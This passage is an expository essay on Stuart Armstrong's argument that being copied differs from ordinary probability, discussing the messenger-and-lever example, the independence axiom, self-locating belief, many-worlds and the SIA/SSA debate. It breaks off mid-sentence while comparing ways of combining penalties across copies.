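# Duplication versus probability: Stuart Armstrong's argument that being copied is not like ordinary uncertainty

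## What does Armstrong argue, and does his example prove it?

*Duplication versus probability* (2018) is a short essay by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, about how to reason when a machine can copy people. A copy, or duplicate, is a second person with the same memories, reasoning and preferences as the first at the moment of copying. Armstrong argues that a certainty of becoming two people differs from a 50% chance of becoming either one. He therefore rejects the natural idea that being copied is a sort of coin toss that decides which of the two people you end up as.

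Armstrong's example is a messenger who falls down a deep hole while carrying urgent news to her general. At the bottom she finds a lever that will create a duplicate of her outside the hole. She could instead break the lever open and use its wiring to climb out, which she thinks would work half the time. If delivering the message matters most to her, she should pull the lever, because the duplicate will remember the message and always deliver it.

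The argument has three steps:

1. The lever beats the rope.
2. So a certainty of being both inside and outside the hole is not the same as a 50% chance of being inside or outside it.
3. The question "but where will I end up?" asks about nothing unknown. Before she touches the lever, the messenger can write down everything that will follow: one person at the bottom, one at the top, both remembering the fall. Nothing in the story is random.

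Armstrong published the essay at the end of a week in which he publicly changed his mind about anthropic probability, which takes account of the fact that you exist and might be any of several observers. On 14 June, in *Anthropics made easy?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2018) wrote that anthropic probability was easier than people thought. His method was to start with a prior, update it on the fact that someone like you exists, and leave multiple copies to decision theory, the study of how to choose. He soon added a note in the middle of the post calling the rest of it obsolete. Little came before the note except an argument that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was fairly safe. On 19 June, in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), he wrote that anthropic probability "is not a coherent concept". The essay with the hole and the lever followed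 the next day. He already had a replacement, because Armstrong (2011) had worked out a way to choose actions without using a probability of being each copy.

### The messenger's sums

Decision theorists usually score a risky option by its expected utility. To calculate it, you multiply the value of each possible result by your credence in it (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) and add the products. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a holiday in Amsterdam is worth 0 to you and one in Cardiff is worth 1, so a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is worth 3/4.

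If a delivered message is worth 1 and a lost one 0, the rope is worth 1/2 and the lever is worth 1. But if the messenger treats copying as a coin toss, she thinks she has a half chance of being the one outside, who delivers the message, and a half chance of being the one still stuck, who doesn't. She then values the lever at 1/2, the same as the rope. If the rope worked 60% of the time, she would prefer it and lose the message 40% of the time, even though the lever would get it through every time. Armstrong is right to call this a mistake.

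It is a mistake because she wants the message to arrive, which is a non-indexical goal, one about how the world turns out, whoever brings that about. Getting out of the hole would be an indexical goal, because it concerns what happens to *her*. The coin-toss sum counts her being in the hole as a failure, which would be right if her goal were indexical but is plainly wrong when she only wants the general to get his news.

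In the comments, Armstrong makes the more technical claim that pulling the lever "violates the independence axiom of expected utility, were duplication a probability." Under the independence axiom, if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. For example, if you like tea more than coffee, you should like "heads tea, tails water" more than "heads coffee, tails water". *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) explains that the axiom forces preferences to be linear in probabilities, which justifies scoring a gamble by a weighted average.

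Armstrong doesn't show his working, but it is short. With only one messenger in the world, "out" is better than "in". If we treat two messengers as the two halves of a gamble, "both out" is two half-chances of "out", and "one out, one in" is the same gamble with one "out" replaced by "in". The axiom implies that this replacement makes things worse. But the general needs to hear the news only once, so it need not make things worse.

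| Messengers outside, of two | Value if copies were chances | Value if only the message counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The values in the middle column rise in equal steps, as the axiom requires. Those in the right-hand column don't, because the first messenger outside provides all the value and the second adds none. So if copies worked like probabilities, a sensible person who cares only about the message would break a basic rule of rational choice.

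Strictly, only the comparison with "both out" involves the axiom. If being copied were like ordinary uncertainty, the lever and a 50% rope would be the same gamble. The messenger would then be preferring a gamble to itself if it chose the lever over that rope, which is even stranger than violating the axiom.

Not every non-indexical goal leads to the clash, either. The clash arises when a goal doesn't add up across copies. Suppose a messenger wants as many people above ground as possible. She values the three rows at 0, 1 and 2, which is consistent with the axiom. She still pulls the lever, because it puts one person outside for certain, while the rope puts out half a person on average. The first two steps of the argument therefore hold for her too, without relying on independence.

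### Two vaccines and three buttons

Wei Dai had made the point about independence nine years earlier, in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). He noticed that the axiom stops making sense for indexical uncertainty, which is not knowing who, where or when you are in a world, even if you know everything else about it. Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the same forum, had searched for earlier mentions of the problem and found none, so he asked whether anyone else had seen it before.

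Armstrong added an example after readers complained that they couldn't follow the argument without one. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Since you both reason identically, you will press the same button.

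Dai doesn't specify the odds, so suppose exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to work. If both copies press A, both get vaccine A, and the chance that at least one of them is safe is 1/2. The same is true if both press B. If both press C, one gets vaccine A and the other gets B, so one of them is certain to be safe.

To a copy who has a 50% credence that she is the original, button C seems to be a coin toss between vaccine A and vaccine B, which she considers equally good. Independence implies that a toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one, yet C is twice as good.

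Pressed for the formal version, Dai gave it in a comment. Let p be the probability of being the original. The axiom implies that

pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A

if and only if

pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

This would require that whether the original should get A or B not depend on what the clone gets, but it does. The first line is false because the clone has A, so giving the original A as well leaves the chance of success at 1/2, while giving the original B raises it to 1. The second line is true because the clone has B, so A is the right choice for the original.

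Dai's diagnosis is the most useful part of the discussion. Independence is reasonable for ordinary chances because at most one of the possibilities is real. If the coin lands heads, the tails world never happens, so what you would have got there can't make your heads prize better or worse. But copies are both real and live in the same world, so what happens to one can change the value of what happens to the other, either through your preferences, as with the vaccines, or physically.

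A commenter supplied numbers for the physical kind. You press a button, forget doing so, and press again, with no way to tell the two occasions apart. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each press. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but at most once. Since you will press the same button both times, X brings in 200p dollars on average and Y brings in 150(2p − p²). X is therefore better when p is above 2/3, although Y looks better whatever p is because $150 is more than $100. At p = 0.9, X averages $180 and Y averages $148.50.

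According to Dai, anyone who applies the usual calculation of probability and value to such cases faces a dilemma. If you describe results locally, as in "this button immunizes me with vaccine A", a result has no fixed value, because its worth depends on what the other copy got. If you describe them globally, as in "this button immunizes both of us with vaccine A", the value is fixed, but it is the same whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original makes no difference. The messenger faces the same problem, since "I am in the hole" is worth 0 if nobody is outside and 1 if her duplicate is.

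Years later, though, a reader objected to the vaccine game, saying that "I get A or B, and the other one gets the opposite" is simply a different thing from "I get A or B". Dai largely agreed. He had been assuming causal decision theory, on which you count only what your own button press causes. If you instead treat your pressing C as evidence that your copy is pressing C too, the result of pressing C is one vaccine each, which was never a mixture of "both get A" and "both get B". He concluded that the vaccine example was probably a stronger argument against causal decision theory than against independence, and was less sure what this meant for the physical cases. The hole example avoids this problem because only one messenger exists when she chooses, so she doesn't have to guess what a second decision-maker will do.

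### Objections

When Armstrong argued that duplication that is certain to happen isn't exactly the same as probability, a commenter reasonably asked, "But who ever said it was?" Armstrong names no opponent, and the commenter held only that the two are somewhat alike. Suppose that whenever you seemed to pick at random among N equally likely things, you and the rest of the universe actually split into N duplicates, one for each result. After many picks, nearly all your duplicates would remember results that looked random. For example, after a hundred two-way splits, about 96% of them would remember between 40 and 60 heads. Armstrong's lever example doesn't undermine this similarity, which concerns what copies see and not what a messenger should do.

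Armstrong claims less in the essay than in its title, writing that duplication is "not necessarily" like splitting a probability. In *Anthropics and Fermi*, posted forty-six minutes later, Armstrong (2018) lists treating duplication as probability as one of two acceptable ways to combine the guesses of different copies, neither better than the other. The view he argues against is a real one, though. Dai describes the standard treatment of indexical uncertainty as working out a probability of being at each location and then maximizing expected utility. A messenger who does this with local results climbs the 60% rope.

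A harder objection is that the example is compatible with expected utility theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina that has the same structure as the vaccine game but involves no copying. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright, because a coin toss is fair. If the only results are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no assignment of values to them can explain her preference. The usual response is to check whether the results as described include everything she cares about. They don't, since "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is not the same result to her as "Ben gets it because I said so". We can describe the messenger's results in the same way. If we count "two of me, one outside" as a single result, which the lever produces with certainty,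 and give it the value 1, the messenger's preference doesn't violate the axiom.

This is correct, but it hardly refutes Armstrong. He said that the lever choice would violate independence *if* duplication were a probability. Someone who keeps the axiom by treating the two copies as parts of one certain result agrees with him that they aren't alternative outcomes of a gamble.

The objection does weaken the third step. Suppose the messenger values results globally but insists on having a credence, p, that she will be the one outside. The message arrives whether she turns out to be the one outside or the one in the hole, so the lever is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 whatever p is. She can therefore keep her credence, and it makes no difference to what she should do. But a credence can be meaningful without affecting a decision, as mine is about whether it rained in Lisbon on some day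 in 1911. So the hole gives no reason to think that "where will I end up?" is an empty question. If it is empty, that has to be because every fact is already known, and that argument would have to succeed without relying on the lever.

Breaking the independence axiom may not be such a telling sign either. *On The Independence Axiom* sets out the best argument for obeying it, based on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. If you always carry out your earlier plans, and at each point consider only what is still possible, then you must obey independence. Someone who breaks the axiom but still considers only what is possible at each point will abandon earlier plans along the way, and can end up paying to swap one option for another and then paying again to swap back. The essay rejects the axiom even for ordinary gambles, arguing that sticking to a plan is enough to prevent such losses. Anyone who accepts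 this can't use a breach of independence to distinguish being copied from ordinary uncertainty. But Hammond's argument fits copies badly in any case. It requires one outcome of the gamble to become impossible when the coin lands, whereas both copies exist after the lever is pulled, and the messenger in the hole can still rely on the one outside.

The strongest objection is simpler. The first two steps of the argument work just as well without a duplicate. The lever could instead ring a bell in a nearby hut, where a hired runner has a sealed copy of the message and orders to set off when he hears it. The lever would still be worth 1 and the rope 1/2, so the messenger would still pull the lever. She would also still be indifferent between one carrier outside and two. Nobody would describe this as a 50% chance of being the runner. These steps therefore show only that having two people is different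 from a gamble between two people, which we already knew.

Something very similar happened to Dai in 2009, when a commenter called cousin_it retold the vaccine game with two ordinary test subjects in separate rooms. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if their presses select different numbers. "What was so interesting about this problem, again?" cousin_it asked. Dai answered that the puzzle had vanished because game theory already allows for players who affect one another, and that the solution never uses a probability of being in either room. He wanted to know whether such probabilities then mean anything. Another commenter thought the whole problem came from the word "you", and advised treating each copy like any other agent.

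I think Armstrong can accept the point about the hired runner and lose very little. People are strongly tempted to treat a duplicate as half a chance of being themselves, though nobody thinks of a stranger that way, and the hole example is good at correcting this mistake. To a messenger who cares about the message, a duplicate is simply another person who can deliver it. One of his commenters objected that a person outside the hole, seeing different things, wouldn't really be you, but whether that's true doesn't matter for this goal.

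It matters a great deal for the other kind of goal, and here Armstrong gives ground himself. Some selfish, indexical preferences, he says, will treat the lever and the rope alike. Take a messenger who doesn't care about the war and just wants to get out. If she counts each of the two future people as half of her future, the lever is worth 1/2 to her, exactly like the rope, and a 60% rope is better. Both out is worth 1, one out is worth 1/2, and none out is worth 0. That is the middle column of the table, so she obeys the independence axiom to the letter. For her, copying works just like a chance. (This assumes that pulling the lever wrecks the wiring. A commenter pointed out that otherwise the one left below could still try the climb, which would bring the lever up to 3/4.)

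So the example settles the matter for people who care about messages, but not for people who care about themselves, who are surely the most anxious to know where they will end up. Armstrong could reply that selfishness is the problem, since he regards most kinds of it as incoherent once copying is possible. But to do her sum, the selfish messenger has to assume that half of her future lies outside the hole, and it is hard to see where she could have got that figure if the question of which one she will be has no answer.

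## Can you be uncertain which copy, or which quantum branch, you are?

Before the messenger pulls the lever, there seems to be nothing for her to be uncertain about. Armstrong also considers a harder moment, just afterwards. Her eyes are already shut, and she keeps them shut for ten seconds. There are now two people, one at the bottom of the hole and one at the top, and neither can tell which she is.

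Armstrong denies that even this is real uncertainty. The two have the same evidence and think the same thoughts, including "Am I at the top or at the bottom?" As long as nothing distinguishes them, he says, they are in effect one agent that is in both places and has nothing more to find out about where it is.

This describes how they will act well, since whatever one decides, the other decides too, but it describes what they know poorly. "I am at the top" is true when one of them thinks it and false when the other does. When they open their eyes, one sees sky and the other sees dirt, and each learns something she couldn't have deduced from a complete description of the scene. Dai called her earlier ignorance indexical uncertainty, and philosophers usually call it self-locating uncertainty. It remains unclear whether probabilities apply to this kind of ignorance.

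### Dr Evil and the sleeper

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) that you can be uncertain which copy you are. In his example, Dr Evil is in his base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from some philosophers. They have built a perfect replica of his base and put a duplicate of him in it, who is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks that Dr Evil should have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

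Elga is applying the indifference principle, under which you should give equal credence to being each of the people in your world whose situation you can't distinguish from your own. The principle covers only people in the same world, so it doesn't require you to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world.

His argument for the principle uses a sleeper named Al. While Al sleeps, experimenters toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in identical rooms. Elga makes three claims about what each should believe on waking:

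1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the coin had nothing to do with the copying.
3. If he learned "either it was heads and I'm Al, or it was tails and I'm the duplicate", it should still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies the same of "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90%, each gets 45%. The heads cases get 5% each, so Al's credence that he is Al is 50%.

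Only the third claim is controversial. To defend it, Elga changes the story so that the experimenters wake only one person, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and leave the other in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information the third claim describes. Elga says this person shouldn't conclude that he is Al just because he remembers being Al. Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would have those memories, so they are no evidence about the coin, and the person's credence in heads should stay where it was.

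Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that the memories don't favour heads but denies that the credence in heads should therefore be 10%. The man who wakes has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite credence that he is Al, he can't keep a definite credence in heads either. Weatherson compares this with a gambler who rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that the gambler has won, she knows that the die showed 2 only if horse 2 came in first. Her credence that the die showed 2 was exactly 1/6, but it is now as vague as her credence that horse 2 won.

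If the man who wakes starts with a 90% credence that he is Al, his credence in heads should rise to 50%, because 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are equal. It stays at 10% only if his starting credence that he is Al is exactly 50%, the figure Elga set out to prove. Elga's point about the memories is a good reason not to favour Al, but having no reason to raise or lower a credence doesn't justify one precise figure.

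More broadly, Weatherson argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good grounds for a particular probability. Someone wondering about a distant war has no such grounds, so a range of probabilities represents her state better than a single one. The blindfolded copies can respect the symmetry between them by giving "I am at the top" and "I am at the bottom" the same range, say 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson also considers a victim with infinitely many numbered duplicates. Equal credence forces her to give every number zero probability, although she is certain that she has one of them, which breaks a standard rule of probability. This is a real problem for equal credence, but it doesn't arise when there are only two people.

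### Nothing picks which copy you are

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further, arguing that only consistency constrains such credences. Suppose you wake without an alarm and wonder whether it is six or seven. Some process in your body woke you, and the world could have gone either way. You can learn about that process and adjust your credence to fit it. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* (2026) describes a contrasting case, an experiment that replaces you with seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. All seven exist whichever one you are, and no process determined which one that is.

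The lack of a process matters because equal credence depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide a die's results into "one" and "not one" and treat these equally, you get 1/2 for a one. We know to use the six faces instead because of how people roll dice. The duplicates have no comparable reason to count people rather than, say, kilograms of body weight. Adlam rejects Elga's coma story for the same reason. When only one person wakes, a coin toss has determined which one, so 10% is an ordinary probability. That probability doesn't apply when both are awake and no process has selected either.

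The forum post *No, you don't need self-locating evidence* takes the opposite view. It argues that if you might be in Paris or in California, each has probability 1/2, whether or not you have a clone in the other place. But without a clone, something sent you to one place and not the other, whereas with a clone there is one of you in each place every time, so there is no "half of the iterations" in which you are in Paris.

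Weatherson and Adlam both accept that the copies don't know where they are, so neither supports Armstrong's claim that there is nothing to be uncertain about. But they do undermine the probability of 1/2 that the messenger who cares only about herself needed for her calculation. She also needed it before pulling the lever, when she was not yet ignorant of where she was.

### A million more copies

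Armstrong's harder case challenges anyone who still assigns a probability to being a particular copy. Pulling the lever makes one copy and, five seconds later, a million more. Suppose the newcomers also appear outside with their eyes shut, and remember having waited five seconds. If they lacked that memory, anyone who remembered the wait would know she was one of the first two.

For the first five seconds there are two people in the dark. If each thinks she is equally likely to be either of them, her credence that she is at the bottom is 1/2. Then there are 1,000,002 people, and by the same reasoning her credence falls to about one in a million. Beliefs don't normally change this way, since nobody has seen or heard anything and everyone knew the fall was coming.

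Elga partly answers this with the example of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. At nine in the evening he knows what time it is, but when he wakes at one he doesn't, although he has seen nothing surprising. The number of moments he can't tell apart from the present one has changed, whereas in the hole the number of people changes. So a change of credence without new evidence isn't absurd in itself, but the example doesn't show that the new credence should match a head count. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes Elga's principle as a separate addition to our physical theories, and says about copies made at different times, "We have no idea what to say in this case".

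People could also use duplication to greatly change what others should believe. Elga worries that Dr Evil could defend himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrenders. He should then think he is probably one of them, and refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and isn't comfortable with it, though he keeps the principle.

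One of Armstrong's commenters offered a more practical defence of the probabilities. Suppose every copy always guesses "top". In the first five seconds half of them are wrong, and afterwards about one in a million is. If each were paid for a correct guess, almost all of them would end up with the money. The commenter thought this sounded "suspiciously like updating probabilities". Ticket prices show the change more clearly, since the guess stays the same. Suppose each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if that copy is at the top. If the copies want the most money in total, they should pay up to 50 cents each at first and almost the full dollar later.

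Armstrong replied that an updateless agent can do all of this. Such an agent decides in advance what to do in every situation, then sticks to that plan. It would plan to pay 50 cents early and nearly a dollar late, because that plan makes the most money. It would act as if its credence had changed, even though it had no view on which copy it was.

Adlam explains why this works. When identical people bet, the best odds depend on whose winnings they want to maximize, and once they have settled that, they have nothing left to find out. In one of her examples, five copies are given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed in proportion, and each must bet on its own number before it can feel how heavy it is. To win the most money in total, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. But if they care about each copy in proportion to its weight, they should bet on 10, assuming the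 heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest combined. The "credence" reflects how much they care about each copy. Similarly, if everyone in the dark cares only about the original messenger, the ticket is worthless to all of them.

This is convincing about bets, but harder to accept about belief. If all million-odd copies were at the top, each could be certain that she was there. But if just one were in the hole, then on Adlam's view a copy who was 99% sure that she was that one would be making no mistake. Adlam considers an objection of this kind and accepts this sudden change. She says that certainty in the first case comes from knowing that *nobody* with these experiences is in the hole, a fact about the world that stops being true when one person is. That is consistent, but most people in the copies' position, with their eyes shut, would still expect to see the sky when they opened them,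 and would think anyone who didn't was unreasonable.

### Many worlds

Armstrong's essay ends with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which implies far more duplicates. A quantum particle can be in a combination of states, such as "spin up" and "spin down", each with a number called an amplitude. The squared size of the amplitude is the quantum measure of that outcome. In experiments, measure matches how often each outcome occurs, which is known as the Born rule. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, every outcome happens. The observer becomes part of the combination, so one version of her sees "up" and another sees "down", in branches that no longer affect each other.

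In the comments, Armstrong gives his case against this in three steps:

1. Duplication is not a probability.
2. Duplication with a measure attached is no different from ordinary duplication.
3. Experience shows measure behaving, at least approximately, like a probability.

So many-worlds looks wrong. To support the second step, Armstrong pointed out that nobody could notice if the measure of everything rose or fell together, and that nothing about measure seems to make a person experience the larger branches. Yet chairs stay solid and people don't pass through walls, as if low measure meant low probability. He admitted that this puzzled him and had moved him towards other interpretations.

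The critic who had questioned whether anyone ever equated duplication with probability accepted that the conclusion would follow, but rejected at least one of the first two steps. Copying a person within a universe may not be the same kind of thing as splitting the universe. The critic had also pointed out earlier that most copies would have random-looking records. After ten two-way splits, for example, 672 of the 1,024 copies have seen between four and six "heads".

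That works for a fair coin, but not when the measures are unequal. Suppose each split gives "heads" a measure of 90% and "tails" 10%. There is still one copy for each outcome, so the number of copies is the same as before.

| "Heads" seen in ten splits | Share of copies | Share of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 65.6% | 1.3% |
| 8 to 10 | 5.5% | 93.0% |

Real experimenters get results like those in the bottom row. If you were equally likely to be any of the copies, you should expect results like those in the top row, and a century of experiments would have refuted many-worlds. The critic said that with measures of 0.9 and 0.1, nine times as much of you ends up in the larger branch. But Armstrong was asking why having nine times as much of you in a branch should make you expect that branch nine times as strongly.

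A deeper problem with counting branches is that, according to Wallace (2026) in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, there is no fact about how many exist, even approximately. We can replace a description that has 100 branches with a finer one that has 10,000. This weakens Armstrong's second step, because there are definitely two messengers after she pulls the lever, whereas branches have nearly definite measures but no definite number. It shows that branching differs from ordinary copying, but not that measure should guide anyone's expectations.

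### The blindfold in the laboratory

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, try to close that gap with something very like Armstrong's blindfold. They agree with him that an observer who knows the full quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement. But a measuring device splits into branches in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. So for a moment after branching, no observer knows the result.

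Sebens and Carroll first argue that Alice shouldn't set her credences by counting branches. A device measures her particle, with equal measure for "up" and "down", and she hasn't looked yet. If she counts branches, she gives "down" a probability of 1/2. Then, only if the result was "up", a second device measures Bob's particle, which splits the "up" branch in two. Counting branches would now lead her to give "down" 1/3, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. This is the million-copies case on a small scale. Sebens and Carroll conclude that her credence in a result should depend only on the state of herself and her device.

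They derive the Born rule from that. In one setup, the first screen shows "up" or "down" with equal measure, and a second screen shows a heart with "up" and a diamond with "down". In another, the second screen is wired the other way round, so it shows the heart with "down" and the diamond with "up".

- The credence in "down" should be the same under both wirings, since the second screen is irrelevant to the first.
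- The credence in the heart should also be the same under both, since the first screen is irrelevant to the second.
- But the heart means "up" under the original wiring and "down" under the other.

So "up" and "down" must get the same credence, 1/2 each. This works only if the measures are equal, because otherwise the rewiring would change the measure of the heart, and the second screen would no longer be in the same state. When "up" has a measure of 2/3, the proof uses changes in the surroundings to divide its branch into two of 1/3 each, which gives three equal branches, two of them "up". For a 90–10 split, you would divide the larger branch into nine. According to *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of the field, the proof is strictly valid only when the measures are in a ratio of whole numbers.

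The argument also assumes that Alice is already two people before she looks. The mathematics is equally consistent with a single Alice in two sets of surroundings, which is close to how Armstrong describes the blindfolded messengers. Sebens and Carroll prefer to say there are two Alices, partly because the single-Alice description depends on how you divide the universe into parts, and partly because the two-Alice description lets her assign probabilities at all.

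They also have to treat quantum branching differently from ordinary copying. For ordinary copies they keep Elga's equal credences, so the messenger's credence does fall to one in a million. Their principle makes an exception when new copies appear elsewhere, because otherwise those copies would have to get zero credence. They make no exception when a branch splits, because the new copies can share the credence of the old one. They admit that this doesn't fully justify the principle, and they call their derivation provisional.

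The review reports that the physicist Adrian Kent forcefully criticized both the concepts and the mathematics. Adlam objects that the symmetry is irrelevant. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) compares it to the symmetry of a dartboard, which you can use to predict where a dart will land only if the throwing is symmetrical too. In many-worlds there is no throw, because nothing selects the branch you will find yourself in. This is a better argument for Armstrong's conclusion than his own. The lever shows how someone with a message to deliver should treat copies, but a blindfolded observer could still let measure guide her expectations, which Adlam and Barandes say she has no reason to do.

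No direct reply to *Against Self-Location* seems to have appeared, and physicists have kept using the credences it attacks. For instance, *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) applies indifference to equal units of the wavefunction, the mathematical object that carries the amplitudes, which builds in the measure from the start. Wallace comes closest to a reply. He thinks that in a quantum universe almost all our beliefs are about our location among the branches, and that probability is branch weight. He cites Adlam as one of the philosophers who reject unmodified quantum mechanics on purely philosophical grounds, and says to them, "I admire your confidence in the deliverances of analytic philosophy". The success of quantum mechanics is a good reason to be wary of rejecting it on those grounds. But that success consists largely of frequencies that match the Born rule, and the dispute is about whether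 many-worlds can explain those frequencies.

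## What happens to SIA and SSA if copying is not probability?

The blindfolded messengers know how many of them there are. If the number of copies instead depends on a coin toss they haven't seen, each is unsure both how the coin landed and of her own place among the copies, and what she thinks about one affects what she should think about the other.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. In the usual version, they wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. In the copying version, Beauty wakes on Monday in room 1 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the experimenters duplicate her in her sleep, and the two Beauties wake in identical rooms, 1 and 2. Nobody tells her the room number until Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should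 be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

Two rules give different answers:

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, then reason as if you were picked at random from the observers within your world. Heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails rooms share the other half.
- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. There is one possible Beauty in the heads world and two in the tails world, all equally likely, so heads gets 1/3.

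They still disagree after Beauty learns her room number.

| Credence in heads | Sunday | Monday, on waking | Tuesday, if room 1 | Tuesday, if room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under SSA, being in room 1 is evidence for heads, because Beauty is certain to be there only if the coin landed heads. Under SIA, she already considers tails more likely when she wakes, and learning that she is in room 1 makes heads and tails equally likely for her again.

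SIA and SSA both assign a probability to being a particular copy. If Armstrong is right that copying isn't probability, both should fail in some cases, and he tried to show which ones in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*.

### Changing your mind on schedule

Armstrong's objection to SIA relies on a principle called conservation of expected evidence. If you know what you will believe in a minute, and you expect no surprises before then, you should believe it now.

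Suppose there is one of you, and someone tosses a coin. On tails, they duplicate you at once and put the duplicate in another room. On heads, they wait a minute and then do the same. During that minute there are two of you if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so under SIA the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of tails. After the minute there are two of you either way, so the odds are even. Since you know the schedule in advance, you spend the minute believing that tails is twice as likely as heads while knowing that you will soon stop believing this without having seen any new evidence.

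SSA avoids this problem but has another. Suppose, for example, that one person is made if a coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. You know you are the last one made so far, so you are either the only person or the tenth of ten. Under SSA the odds are 10 to 1 on heads, because you were certain to be this person if the coin landed heads but had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails. You can pull a lever that will make nine more people, but only if the coin landed heads. If you pull it, there are ten people either way, so the odds become even. Your credence in heads drops from 10/11 to 1/2, even though the coin landed before you pulled the lever.

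Armstrong also argued against a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which he had rediscovered a few days earlier. Under this rule, you update on the fact that someone exists with exactly your experiences, including the irrelevant details. Suppose a coin toss creates one copy of you on heads and two on tails, and each copy then watches its own separate series of tosses. At first, both worlds are certain to contain someone with your experiences, so the odds are even. After each copy has seen one toss, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of tails. After two they are 7 to 4, and they approach 2 to 1 as the tosses continue, whatever the results.

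Several readers defended SIA by arguing that your probabilities change because you lose knowledge. Before the copying you know that you aren't a duplicate, and afterwards you don't. Armstrong answered that the toss is in the past and that the duplicates remember everything their predecessor knew, so they could reason from her position if her knowledge mattered. The reply was that they can't, because a duplicate isn't sure that she has a past self.

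He gave a better answer in 2026, in *Anthropic reasoning with duplication is not consistent*. Suppose you think you are in room 1 because the door says so. If you know today that tomorrow you will find the same number on both doors, you already no longer know which room you are in. In the comments he added that Beauty could go to sleep in room 1 and wake in one of two rooms picked at random, with no copying. She would no longer know where she was, but her probabilities would still obey all the usual rules. So losing track of your location can't be the whole explanation, and the extra copy must matter in some other way.

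Another reader imagined that there is one copy of you in each of two apartments, and you are 50–50 about which one you are in. In a minute, someone will add another copy to the first apartment. The reader thought you should then change your belief, despite learning nothing new ("Obviously yes"). Anyone who accepts the indifference principle will agree and move to 2/3 for the first apartment, as with the million extra messengers. But SSA also gives 2/3, because all three copies definitely exist. The example shows that a foreseeable shift can be reasonable when the question is where you are, but Armstrong was objecting to a shift in what you believe about a coin that has already landed.

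Some readers accepted both results. One called them "pretty mild" and pointed out that we often change the probability of past events by acting. If you stretch your arm in ten minutes, you learn that the past was the kind that leads to arm-stretching. But the analogy doesn't extend to the lever, because your past helps cause your stretching, whereas the coin has no influence on whether you pull. A second reader noted that the lever does nothing if SSA counts only people who were the last of the original batch. That is true, but then the odds were even from the start, and the result depends entirely on whom you count.

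The reader who found the paradoxes mild saw nothing incoherent in a follower of SIA expecting to believe something else later, as you would if you knew someone was going to brainwash you. But you would regard the brainwashed belief as a mistake, while a follower of SIA has to regard both the earlier and the later odds as correct. Armstrong asked whether the earlier self should then force the later one to keep the earlier odds of 2 to 1, and if not, why she trusts those odds.

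### Adding up or averaging

Armstrong had often heard the objection that his decision theory leaves open what we should actually expect to see through our telescopes. In *Anthropics and Fermi*, he tries to answer this without assuming a probability of being anyone in particular. He penalises bad estimates and looks for the one with the lowest penalty. This works for ordinary probabilities if the penalty is chosen well. For instance, if the penalty is the squared error and rain has a 70% chance, you minimise your expected penalty by saying 70%.

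With copies, you also have to decide how to combine their penalties. Say each Beauty announces the same probability q for tails when she wakes. If the coin landed heads, there is one Beauty and her penalty is q². If it landed tails, there are two, and each has a penalty of (1 − q)².

If you *average* the penalties within each world, the expected penalty is

½q² + ½(1 − q)².

This is lowest when q = 1 − q, so q is 1/2, the SSA answer. If you *add* them, the tails world counts double:

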